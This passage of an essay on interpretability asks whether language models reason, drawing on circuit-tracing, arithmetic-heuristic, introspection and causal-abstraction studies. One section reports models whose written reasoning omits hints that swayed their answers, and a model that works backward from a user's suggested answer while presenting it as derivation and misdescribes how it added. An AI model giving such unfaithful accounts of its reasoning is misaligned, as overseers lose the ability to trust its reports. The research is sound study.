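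None of this shows that the trained network could form a comparable representation of another game. Wu, whose two systems shared a map that only one of them could replace, points out that we have to ask which system did the learning. Here, the system that learned about the board from lists of moves alone was the network together with a training program that adjusted its weights over 20 million games. Without that program the weights stay fixed, and the network might play Othello perfectly but learn nothing from a few hundred games played under other rules.

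Further training may do less than expected to make a network use the information found inside it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), the study of networks trained on orbits, also gave Othello networks a small amount of training on new tasks. A network that relied on the board to learn these tasks should extend what it learned to other games that reach the same position. The networks made legal moves nearly 100 per cent of the time, but they did not use the board in this way to learn the new tasks.

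Acquiring a representation can involve different abilities, such as applying a rule after being told it and finding the rule from examples. Wu imagines devices that may or may not have a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge, and a system that sorts them by the rule "trigger and charge". If someone tells the system a new rule, "(trigger or gate) and charge", it may apply that rule correctly to all 16 possible devices, and so it has acquired something new. The same system may be unable to find the new rule from examples, even though six well-chosen examples are enough to distinguish that rule from the five others Wu considers.

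Another system might find the rule whenever it is given those six examples, but fail when it has to choose its own. If it can ask about any of 16 devices but always asks about the one with no trigger, gate, shield or charge, it will learn nothing, because all six rules exclude that device.

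## Whether an answer was reached by reasoning

A system has reasoned its way to an answer if it first reached at least one intermediate conclusion that depended on the premises, and the answer depended on that conclusion. For example, a person might work out that Dallas is in Texas, and from this that the capital of its state is Austin. Someone who has only memorised that "Dallas" goes with "Austin" would give the same answer without reasoning. Similarly, a model can use a representation of France to name the French capital without reasoning, because recalling a stored fact takes only one step.

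The claim therefore implies two predictions that a correct answer cannot confirm. If we change the premise from Dallas to Oakland, the intermediate conclusion should change from Texas to California. If we keep Dallas but change the intermediate conclusion to California, the answer should change to Sacramento.

### A strict definition and a looser one

Some researchers think that language models cannot reason at all. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) sums up the usual definitions of reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically. A language model turns a text into probabilities for the next token, and it is trained to match the statistics of other texts. Nothing in its design or training forces it to respect logic. Højer concludes that when its output looks logical, the model is reproducing regularities in its data, and that this is better called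 "inference" in the statistical sense.

Højer suggests two ways to measure how closely a model follows logic. Suppose a text states that all swans are birds and that Sam is a swan. The model should assign a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is small, to the conclusion that Sam is a bird. Rewording the premises should change its probabilities by no more than a small amount ε. If the conclusion gets 0.98 with one wording and 0.71 with another, δ is at least 0.29 and ε at least 0.27. But even excellent scores would not persuade Højer that the model reasons, since they would only measure how stable its predictions are.

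If reasoning requires a guarantee of logical consistency, no experiment on a model's answers can show that it reasons. People have no such guarantee either, so this definition may exclude them too. Højer's description of a language model also doesn't specify how the model gets from the text to the probabilities. Similarly, we could describe both adding devices as turning pairs of numbers into sums, even though only one of them carries digits.

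At the other extreme, Højer quotes a survey by Jie Huang and Kevin Chang that allows for "informal reasoning", drawing conclusions from intuition, experience and common sense. Language models can easily qualify as reasoners on this definition, but a system that recalls a memorised answer might too. A definition that requires an intermediate conclusion with the right causes and effects excludes simple recall without demanding perfect logic. Language models can reason by that definition, and interventions can show whether one did so in a particular case.

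### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". Since it wrote nothing before the answer, any intermediate conclusion had to be in its activations.

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a stand-in that imitates much of the model's processing with 30 million features, many of which respond to one recognisable concept. They traced how the features affected one another as the stand-in processed the sentence. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". But the stand-in is an imperfect copy, so the traced path was only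 a hypothesis about Haiku.

To test this, the researchers intervened on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" left the Texas features largely unaffected. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a similar sentence about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento", although the text still mentioned Dallas.

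The California features might have promoted the word "Sacramento" directly, without representing a state whose capital the model then looked up. Using the same features with a question about the state's largest city would help settle this, since the answer should be Los Angeles if the features represent California. Swapping France and Japan in a later Claude model passed a test of this kind.

The researchers also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. Haiku seems to have both reasoned and used a shortcut to reach the same answer, so it makes more sense to ask how much the answer depended on the intermediate conclusion than to ask which of the two the model did.

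A medical example involves more premises. The researchers told Haiku about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, pain on the right side of her abdomen and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested disturbed vision, a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The question never named pre-eclampsia, but features for it were active, mainly because of the pregnancy and the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku instead suggested loss of appetite, a symptom of gall bladder disease, which the model had also represented as a possible diagnosis.

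These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures only a small part of what happens in the model. The experiments show that Haiku sometimes uses intermediate conclusions, but they don't measure how often.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku also gets 36 + 59 right without writing any working. Lindsey and colleagues found that it uses two parallel routes. One combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits and retrieves the fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

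This method works as long as the estimate is close enough. If the estimate were 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is ten too low. A person who forgot to carry would make the same error, so we could not tell from the wrong answer alone which method had failed.

The features that combine 6 and 9 are also useful outside explicit sums. Some academic citations give a journal's volume number and year, and if the journal's founding date implies that volume 36 appeared 36 years after 1959, the year should be 1995. The same features were active when Haiku predicted that year, and replacing them with features for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. Haiku was therefore not simply recalling a stored answer to one familiar sum.

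When asked how it had got 95, Haiku wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers found no sign of this procedure, only the two routes. They suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition through different processes. Its training text contains many explanations by people who carry the 1, and the model can imitate these without access to its own method.

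### Can a set of heuristics be reasoning?

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found that several language models do arithmetic with a large collection of heuristics, which are rules of thumb that help in some cases without guaranteeing the right answer. Their main example is a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. One of its units is active for subtractions whose answers lie between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158, and raises the scores of numbers in that range.

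A few such rules can narrow the choice quickly. Suppose one rule favours numbers from 150 to 180, another favours numbers that end in 8, and a third favours those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 also fits the third. In the network, each rule adds a little to the scores of the numbers it favours, and the network outputs the number with the highest total.

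About 200 units in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent of the layer's units, were enough to produce the right answers. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the most important units to a recognisable rule. When they disabled all the units that followed one rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95 per cent, on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The remaining rules could often still produce the answer. The model also had applicable rules for the problems it got wrong, but those rules gave slightly less total support to the right answer.

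Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor a memorised list of answers. They caution that they looked for rules people would recognise, and that the models they studied receive a number such as 226 as one token. The schoolbook method needs separate digits, so models that receive one digit at a time might work differently.

These models may still be able to reason about numbers. A shopper who adds £36 and £59 might think "a little over 90" and "it ends in 5", and conclude that the total is £95. She has reasoned, even though she never carried the 1. Haiku's method meets the same standard, because its estimate and its last digit each depend on both numbers, and its answer depends on the estimate and the last digit together.

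The case that Llama reached its answer by reasoning is weaker. We can interpret the unit for 150 to 180 as representing the conclusion that the answer lies in that range, but disabling the unit shows only that it affects the answer. To show that the model uses it as a conclusion, we would have to activate a unit for a different range and see whether the answer moved into that range. Some of the rules also connect particular inputs so directly to particular answers that they seem closer to memory than to reasoning.

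The unreliability of heuristics is a poor reason to deny that using them can be reasoning. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) note that people often judge "A and B" to be more likely than A alone, though it never can be. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer two, without noticing that Noah built the Ark. Psychologists attribute such errors to heuristics that people use in certain situations, and don't conclude that people can't reason. Grzankowski and colleagues think we should treat language models' errors the same way.

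The comparison is limited because people can usually recognise these mistakes when someone points them out, and can then use a more careful method. That is why we think they have another ability besides the heuristic. We need separate evidence that a model has such an ability. For example, we could ask it to write out the addition one digit at a time and test whether its answers then depend on the carry.

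### When the written reasoning leaves out the cause

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but the case of 36 + 59 gives us reason to check whether this text records how they reached the answer. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, and its features showed that it had got this figure by dividing 4 by 5.

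When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's working changed to reach the new one. On an easier problem that required the square root of 64, it found 8 whatever the user suggested. Haiku did reason about the cosine, in the sense that it worked out which value would lead to 4. But it started from the user's answer, and in its written argument it presented the value as a step towards that answer.

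Researchers can find cases where a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer, even without access to the model's internals. In "Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models a series of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A. The models then became more likely to choose A on new questions, and they wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

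Yanda Chen and colleagues tested newer models in "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025). They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at the cases where the model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) asked two models to judge whether the writer of a story about a moral conflict was in the wrong. In one condition, the user suggested that the writer was in the wrong.

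| Model | Agreement with community verdicts, no suggestion | Agreement with a suggestion | Responses that acknowledged the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 76.2% | 72.6% | at least 4 of 500 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8 billion weights) | 72.3% | 62.5% | 113 of 500 |

These figures show that the suggestion could change Gemma's verdicts without appearing in the text. They do not mean that nearly all of its explanations were misleading, because unlike Chen's figures, they cover all the responses, and Gemma had less reason to mention the suggestion when it would have given the same verdict anyway.

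Im and colleagues then kept each response fixed and compared the probabilities of its next words with and without the user's suggestion in the prompt. Much of the suggestion's influence passed through activations at the words of the question and at spaces, line breaks and punctuation. In one example, removing this influence made Gemma more likely to write that the author felt "guilt" after an apology, and less likely to write "suspicious". Someone who read only the finished response would have no reason to connect the word choice with the suggestion.

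An argument may have helped to produce an answer even if it leaves out another cause of that answer. A judge may look harder for evidence because she dislikes a defendant, yet still base her verdict on the evidence she finds. Tests with hints therefore reveal what a model's written reasoning leaves out, but we need a different test to find out whether the model uses that reasoning.

### Why deleting the reasoning misleads

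One test is to delete part of the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes, but *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) shows why the result is hard to interpret. Mendi and Bent gave Qwen3, a model with 8 billion weights, transcripts of group conversations and had it decide whether an assistant should speak next or stay silent. The model could reason in writing first or decide immediately.

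Cutting the system's reasoning off halfway changed 27.7 per cent of the decisions it had made after complete reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with neutral text of the same length changed 40.3 per cent, so the first result may not mean that the missing half had determined more than a quarter of the decisions.

When Qwen3 didn't reason, it chose to speak in 98.9 per cent of the cases in which it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2 per cent when it did. Deleting its reasoning removes the argument's content, but it also disrupts the format in which the model makes careful decisions, and can push it back towards speaking almost every time. Nearly all the decisions that changed went from silence to speaking.

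Keeping half of the real reasoning preserved 12.6 per cent more of the original decisions than meaningless filler did. Mendi and Bent take this as evidence that the content of the reasoning has a modest influence of its own. Even this comparison is imperfect, because filler may disrupt the format more than an unfinished argument does.

They also trained probes to predict the decision from the model's activations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.66 before the reasoning began, hardly better than a program that read only the conversation, which scored 0.63. The probes did no better three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, but scored 0.98 at the end. This suggests the model had not made its decision in advance and then invented an argument for it. But by the end, the probes may have been detecting a conclusion the model had already written down.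 With longer, more natural conversations, there was some sign of the decision before the reasoning began.

A model may have used its written reasoning even if deleting that reasoning doesn't change the answer, because it may have a second route to the answer, like Haiku's direct connection from Dallas to Austin. If a model performs better when it writes out its reasoning, that doesn't prove that it uses what the text means. Højer cites evidence that even invalid reasoning can improve performance on some tasks, perhaps because writing more tokens lets the model do more calculation.

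A more informative test would change one step of the reasoning and keep its form the same. If the reasoning states that the group has accepted the wrong deadline, we can change "wrong" to "right" and see whether the model now stays silent. In "Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into written reasoning and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task.

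### How people explain their choices

People also misreport why they did things. "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They said they had chosen based on quality. No one mentioned position, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had made a difference.

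Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an older experiment by Norman Maier that resembles the tests with hints. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier brushed against a cord as if by accident and set it swinging. Many then solved the problem within a minute, but fewer than a third acknowledged that the swinging cord had helped.

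Nisbett and Wilson found that outsiders who had only heard about an experiment often guessed the same reasons that the participants gave. They inferred that participants were drawing on common beliefs about why people do things, and had no special access to the causes of their own behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues explain Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 in a similar way.

If we hold people and models to the same standard, a false explanation does not show that either cannot reason. Maier's participants solved the problem even though they explained their solution wrongly. A model's fluent explanation is also no better evidence about its reasoning than a shopper's praise for the stockings is about hers.

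The timing of a report may matter too. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in "Verbal Reports as Data" (1980) that people report their thoughts more reliably when they speak during a task than when they explain themselves afterwards. Haiku explained its sum afterwards, while Chen's models wrote their reasoning before answering. But Chen's models often did not mention the hints, which suggests that timing alone does not make a report complete.

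### Planting a concept and asking about it

Nisbett and Wilson could check people's reports because the experimenters had arranged the causes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) arranges the cause inside a model. He takes a pattern of activations that represents a known concept, such as bread, adds it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asks the model whether it notices anything.

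*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the wording for one version of the test. The prompt explains that a researcher wants to know how well the model can detect planted thoughts, then asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. Another language model scores the replies. A reply that reports a planted thought and names an unrelated concept counts as detection but not identification.

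The timing of the model's report matters because a planted concept can make the model start writing about bread, and it could then infer from its own text that something had happened. In the trials that impressed Lindsey, the model reported a planted thought before its output could have revealed the concept, so the information must have come from its activations.

According to Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected planted concepts in about 20 per cent of trials, and less capable models did much worse. This rate means little unless we also know how often a model reports a planted concept when there is none. If it did so in 20 per cent of trials without one, its reports would be no evidence that a concept had been planted. If it did so in only 2 per cent, then by Bayes's theorem a report would multiply the odds that a concept had been planted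 by 10, while a denial would multiply them by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. Such a model's reports would therefore deserve much more weight than its denials.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test with large open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. The models could detect that something was unusual even when they could not reliably identify it. When they guessed wrongly, they tended to name common, concrete things. This resembles how the shoppers gave plausible explanations when they didn't have the real ones. The results suggest that detecting a change and knowing its content are separate abilities, and that the models are better at the first.

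A report about reasoning depends on the second ability, because a model that can only notice a disturbance can't report that it concluded "Texas" on the way to "Austin". We could test this by combining the two experiments, replacing Texas with California while Haiku completes the sentence about Dallas, then asking which state it had in mind. If it answers "California", its report follows the state that produced "Sacramento". If it answers "Texas", it has probably worked out a sensible explanation from the sentence, as any reader could.

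## Whether interventions single out one mechanism

When researchers replaced Texas with California, Haiku answered "Sacramento", so it could not have been using only a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. But several other explanations could still fit this result. Anderson thought that internal evidence might settle disputes that behavioural evidence could not. If internal evidence can ever single out one mechanism, it should do so in a neural network, where researchers can record and change everything.

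### The Clock and the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) seemed to be a success of this kind. Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small networks to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 58, with sums starting again from 0 after 58, as hours start again after 12. Two of the networks, A and B, reached perfect accuracy. In both, the activations for the 59 numbers lay on several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each. But the two networks seemed to use the circles differently.

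Network B seemed to add angles, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is 300 degrees from the top and 3 is 90 degrees from it. Together they make 390 degrees, which is a full turn and 30 degrees more, and 1 is at 30 degrees. A network that stores positions as coordinates can add two angles u and v by multiplying, since

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

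Network A seemed to use the Pizza algorithm, which finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the clock face. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies between the centre and the spot halfway from 12 to 1, and so does the midpoint of 11 and 2. The midpoint of 6 and 7 lies on the opposite side of the centre, but on the same line through it. All pairs that add up to 1 on the clock have midpoints on this line, and each of the other totals has its own line, so the network only has to identify the line, or the pair of opposite pizza slices around it.

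This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 3 and 9 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 4 and 10, but the totals are 12 and 2. With 59 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but some midpoints are so close to the centre that a network can easily confuse them. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

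The two algorithms give different scores to a possible answer c. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores for a + b are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The Clock and Pizza scores are both normally highest for the right total, but the Pizza score also depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On the clock face, the right answer has a Pizza score of 0.97 for 12 + 1 and only 0.26 for 10 + 3, while its Clock score is 1 in both cases.

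Zhong and colleagues tested for this with a measure called distance irrelevance. It is close to 0 if the distance between the two numbers almost completely determines the score of the right answer, and close to 1 if the distance makes no difference. They also compared the effect of slightly moving the first number's position with that of slightly moving the second's. The two effects should be the same if only the midpoint matters. Finally, they removed some of the circles.

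| Test | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Similarity between the effects of moving each number | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Accuracy with three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

With one circle left, A's accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it got every sum wrong at certain distances, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. The Pizza formula also accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in A's scores on each circle, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. A and B probably differ because B had a working attention mechanism, which can multiply and lets a network vary how much weight it gives to each token, whereas in A those weights were fixed.

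Distance irrelevance is behavioural evidence because measuring it requires only the networks' output scores. An examiner who saw only the final answers would have missed it, because both networks always answered correctly.

### One algorithm or two?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the networks use different algorithms. They downloaded A and B and grouped all the units that respond to the same circle. In both networks, each group's combined activations formed a filled disc, as midpoints would. They then trained 703 networks of each design and found the two designs very similar. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. They also found that neither distance irrelevance nor the comparison of small movements always separated the two designs.

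In their own results, the designs still differed by more than chance would explain, and in networks with working attention a few units responded partly to the sum of the two numbers, which requires some multiplication. Network B may therefore use mostly Pizza with a little Clock. Zhong and colleagues had already suggested that such hybrids exist.

A more abstract description fits both networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 12 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 4. Similarly, one group of units in A favours roughly every fourth number, and combining the groups narrows the options to one answer.

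There is more agreement about the circles, which *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls a robust regularity across studies of this task. But by a strict standard, only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained had circles, and some of the others had the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

Whether A and B share a mechanism therefore depends partly on how much detail we count as part of the mechanism. But the dispute over the Clock is also factual, because the two sides disagree about whether B mainly multiplies.

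### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

Researchers usually test a few explanations they find plausible. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) instead used networks small enough that they could search for every explanation of certain kinds. Their main example had two layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

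Several algorithms compute this function from simpler steps. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then outputs 1 if only the first check succeeds. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then outputs 1 if either check succeeds.

Méloux and colleagues tried the two strategies that researchers use on larger networks. One strategy is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when the experimenters remove everything else, and then assign a logical step to each unit in it. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly. Each had an average of 535.8 interpretations consistent with its activations, or more than 45,000 explanations in total.

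The other strategy starts with an algorithm and uses swaps like those of Geiger and colleagues to look for places in the network that hold the algorithm's intermediate results. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network, and both passed every swap. Together, the two algorithms fitted the network in 159 different ways.

As the networks' layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm strategy. The circuit strategy never left just one explanation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but adding more than about four functions didn't reduce it further. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

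These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree about what the network calculates. Two circuits count as different if one has an extra connection, and two explanations count as incompatible if they put the same algorithm in different places. Requiring every step to be a logical operation also creates some of the competing explanations. Suppose a unit adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we treat activations above 0.5 as "yes", the unit computes whether at least one input is 1, but if we set the threshold at 1.5, it computes whether both are. Both interpretations fit, but it may be better to say that the unit counts how many inputs are 1.

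Two different algorithms succeeded in the swaps, which is harder to explain away because swaps were supposed to distinguish between algorithms that give the same answers. Preferring simple explanations still left more than one.

### When the translation does the work

To swap an intermediate result, researchers need a rule that translates activations into an algorithm's variables. The simplest rule assigns particular units to each variable. Many researchers allow linear translations, in which a variable corresponds to weighted sums of many units. The definition of causal abstraction requires neither restriction.

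Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any restriction the test is empty. If the translation can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task will pass every swap on any network, given five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is with texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input.
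- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

These assumptions are fairly mild for large networks. They make the result possible because activations that identify the input also determine the algorithm's intermediate value. A complicated enough translation can work out that value, replace it with another, calculate the algorithm's new answer, and choose activations that make the rest of the network give that answer. The translation does this calculation, but the experimenters credit it to the network. Chalmers's labels for the strip of paper did much the same for the table device.

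The proof shows only that such a translation exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could find one. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm first works out whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, then names the other. With a complicated translation, the algorithm passed almost every swap on untrained language models with random weights. These models could not do the task, so they did not even meet the fifth assumption. A system can therefore get a nearly perfect score without having the capacity at all.

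Linear translations were more informative. In a model with 410 million weights, their scores rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance, and came close to perfect only at the end. But they sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so a linear translation may also perform part of the task itself.

Not every algorithm was easy to fit in practice. On a different task, an algorithm that only copied the first of four items scored about 50 per cent with every translation, no better than guessing between yes and no. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their translations were still not powerful enough. The theorem guarantees that a suitable translation exists, but not that anyone can find it with limited data.

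### Getting the right effect by the wrong route

Even a simple linear intervention can mislead, because swapping activations can change a model's answer as expected by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*).

Suppose one layer contains two numbers. The first is 1 when the input is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and −1 when it is "The Colosseum is in", but no later part of the model uses it. The second is 0 for both inputs, but setting it to 1 would make the model output "Paris". The model normally gets the locations from somewhere else.

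| | First number | Second number | Sum | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 1 | 0 | 1 | Paris |
| Colosseum | −1 | 0 | −1 | Rome |
| Colosseum after the swap | 0 | 1 | 1 | Paris |

An experimenter looking for the location in this layer might try the direction that gives both numbers equal weight. Their sum is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum. To raise the Colosseum's sum to 1 along this direction, the experimenter has to add 1 to each number. This makes the second number 1, and the model puts the Colosseum in Paris.

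The direction appears to hold the landmark's location because the intervention combines two numbers, one that carries the location but doesn't affect the answer, and another that can affect the answer but doesn't carry the location. Swapping either number separately would expose the mistake, because the answer wouldn't change. Nothing uses the first number, and the second is 0 both before and after the swap.

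Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in a language model completing sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. They searched for the best direction and found one in a layer that, according to earlier work, contributed almost nothing to the answer. The layer may really have two states that carry the information and normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because they expect to find similar directions in every layer of this type that lies between two parts of a model that pass the information on.

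Editing a fact can have the same problem, which weakens Budding's argument from the edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Other researchers found that such edits also work in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored, and Makelov and colleagues explain this by showing that an edit can activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use. If that happened here, the edit shows that changing one place in the model can alter many sentences about the tower, but not that the model used that place to produce such sentences before the edit.

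### Can stricter tests leave only one explanation?

An obvious response is to allow only simple translations. This excludes the translations that performed the task for an untrained network, but it assumes that networks store information simply, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some information is not stored linearly. Simple translations can still leave rival explanations. The misleading direction found by Makelov and colleagues was linear, and Méloux and colleagues found rivals by searching among groups of individual units.

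Another response is to require correct predictions for new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a complicated translation on sentences with names that weren't in its training data, it scored low, although it had worked on new sentences with familiar names. The new inputs therefore have to differ in a way that matters. This requirement also makes an explanation easier to refute, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, report recent calls for claims about mechanisms to be falsifiable and reproducible. But it can't separate explanations that agree on every input, which is a problem for "exclusive or" because it has only four inputs, apart from small amounts of noise.

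Combining independent methods is more promising. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, earlier work had indicated where a model stores information about the positions of names. They found a direction there that had the expected effect, then ran further experiments to check its role in the model's calculation. A dormant route would be unlikely to pass all these tests. However, it can be hard to tell whether methods are independent. Zhong and colleagues had two measures that favoured the Clock for network B, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues think both only reflect how closely the units' responses to the two numbers are aligned.

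We might also accept several explanations if they make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same observations. They also report that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues defended their search method against Makelov's criticism partly by arguing that its explanations still let researchers predict and control a model.

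That is a good defence if we only want control. But two explanations are equally good only for the predictions they share, and explanations that have made the same predictions so far may predict different results in the next experiment. Someone who thinks the model gets the Eiffel Tower's location from the two numbers in the example will expect it to lose the location if both are set to 0. In fact the answer will stay the same, because the first number has no effect and the second is already 0.

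### Identifying a mechanism and establishing a capacity

The dispute about the Clock and the Pizza casts no doubt on whether the networks can add, because an examiner can ask all 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions. Conversely, the untrained models show that fitting an algorithm to a network does not establish that the network can do the task.

The mechanism matters more when we ask how far a capacity extends. Both networks can add under normal conditions, but they would not keep that capacity under the same kinds of damage. If damage left network A with a single circle, we would expect it to fail on numbers that are nearly opposite each other, but we would not expect this of a network that used the Clock.

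Some claims about capacities include a claim about the mechanism. For example, the claim that a system reasoned requires that it reached an intermediate conclusion. Rival explanations undermine such a claim only if some of them leave out that conclusion.

A task from Sutter and colleagues gives an example of each, with colours here in place of their lists of numbers. A network sees four cards and answers yes if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair does. For red, red, blue, green, the answer is no. Consider three algorithms:

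- Both pairs: work out whether the first two match and whether the last two match, then compare the results.
- First pair: work out whether the first two match, then do the rest in one step.
- Copy: record the colour of the first card, then do everything else in one step.

Suppose our experiments rule out Copy but don't distinguish between the other two explanations. We don't know the whole mechanism, but both imply that the network works out whether the first two cards match, so we can accept that claim. Only one implies that the network separately works out whether the last two match, so we can't yet accept that.

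If First pair and Copy are the remaining explanations, the claim about the first two cards is also in doubt. We can test it by taking the intermediate result from a run that begins red, blue and putting it into the run with red, red, blue, green. If First pair is correct, the network now treats the first two cards as different, so neither pair matches and the answer changes to yes. If Copy is correct, the swap replaces red with red, and the answer stays no.

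Two explanations of why Haiku answered "Austin" could place "Texas" in different layers and both imply that Haiku first concluded that Dallas was in Texas. If the supposed Texas features only promote the word "Austin", Haiku did not draw that conclusion. An experiment that rules out this possibility is therefore more useful than one that identifies the layer.

A complicated enough translation can always produce a rival explanation that disagrees, so we can't require every conceivable rival to agree. We can instead fix the permitted translations before the experiment, require them to work on new kinds of input, and reject any method that finds the same intermediate conclusion in an untrained network. If the remaining explanations still disagree about whether the network reached that conclusion, the experiments have not shown that it reasoned.
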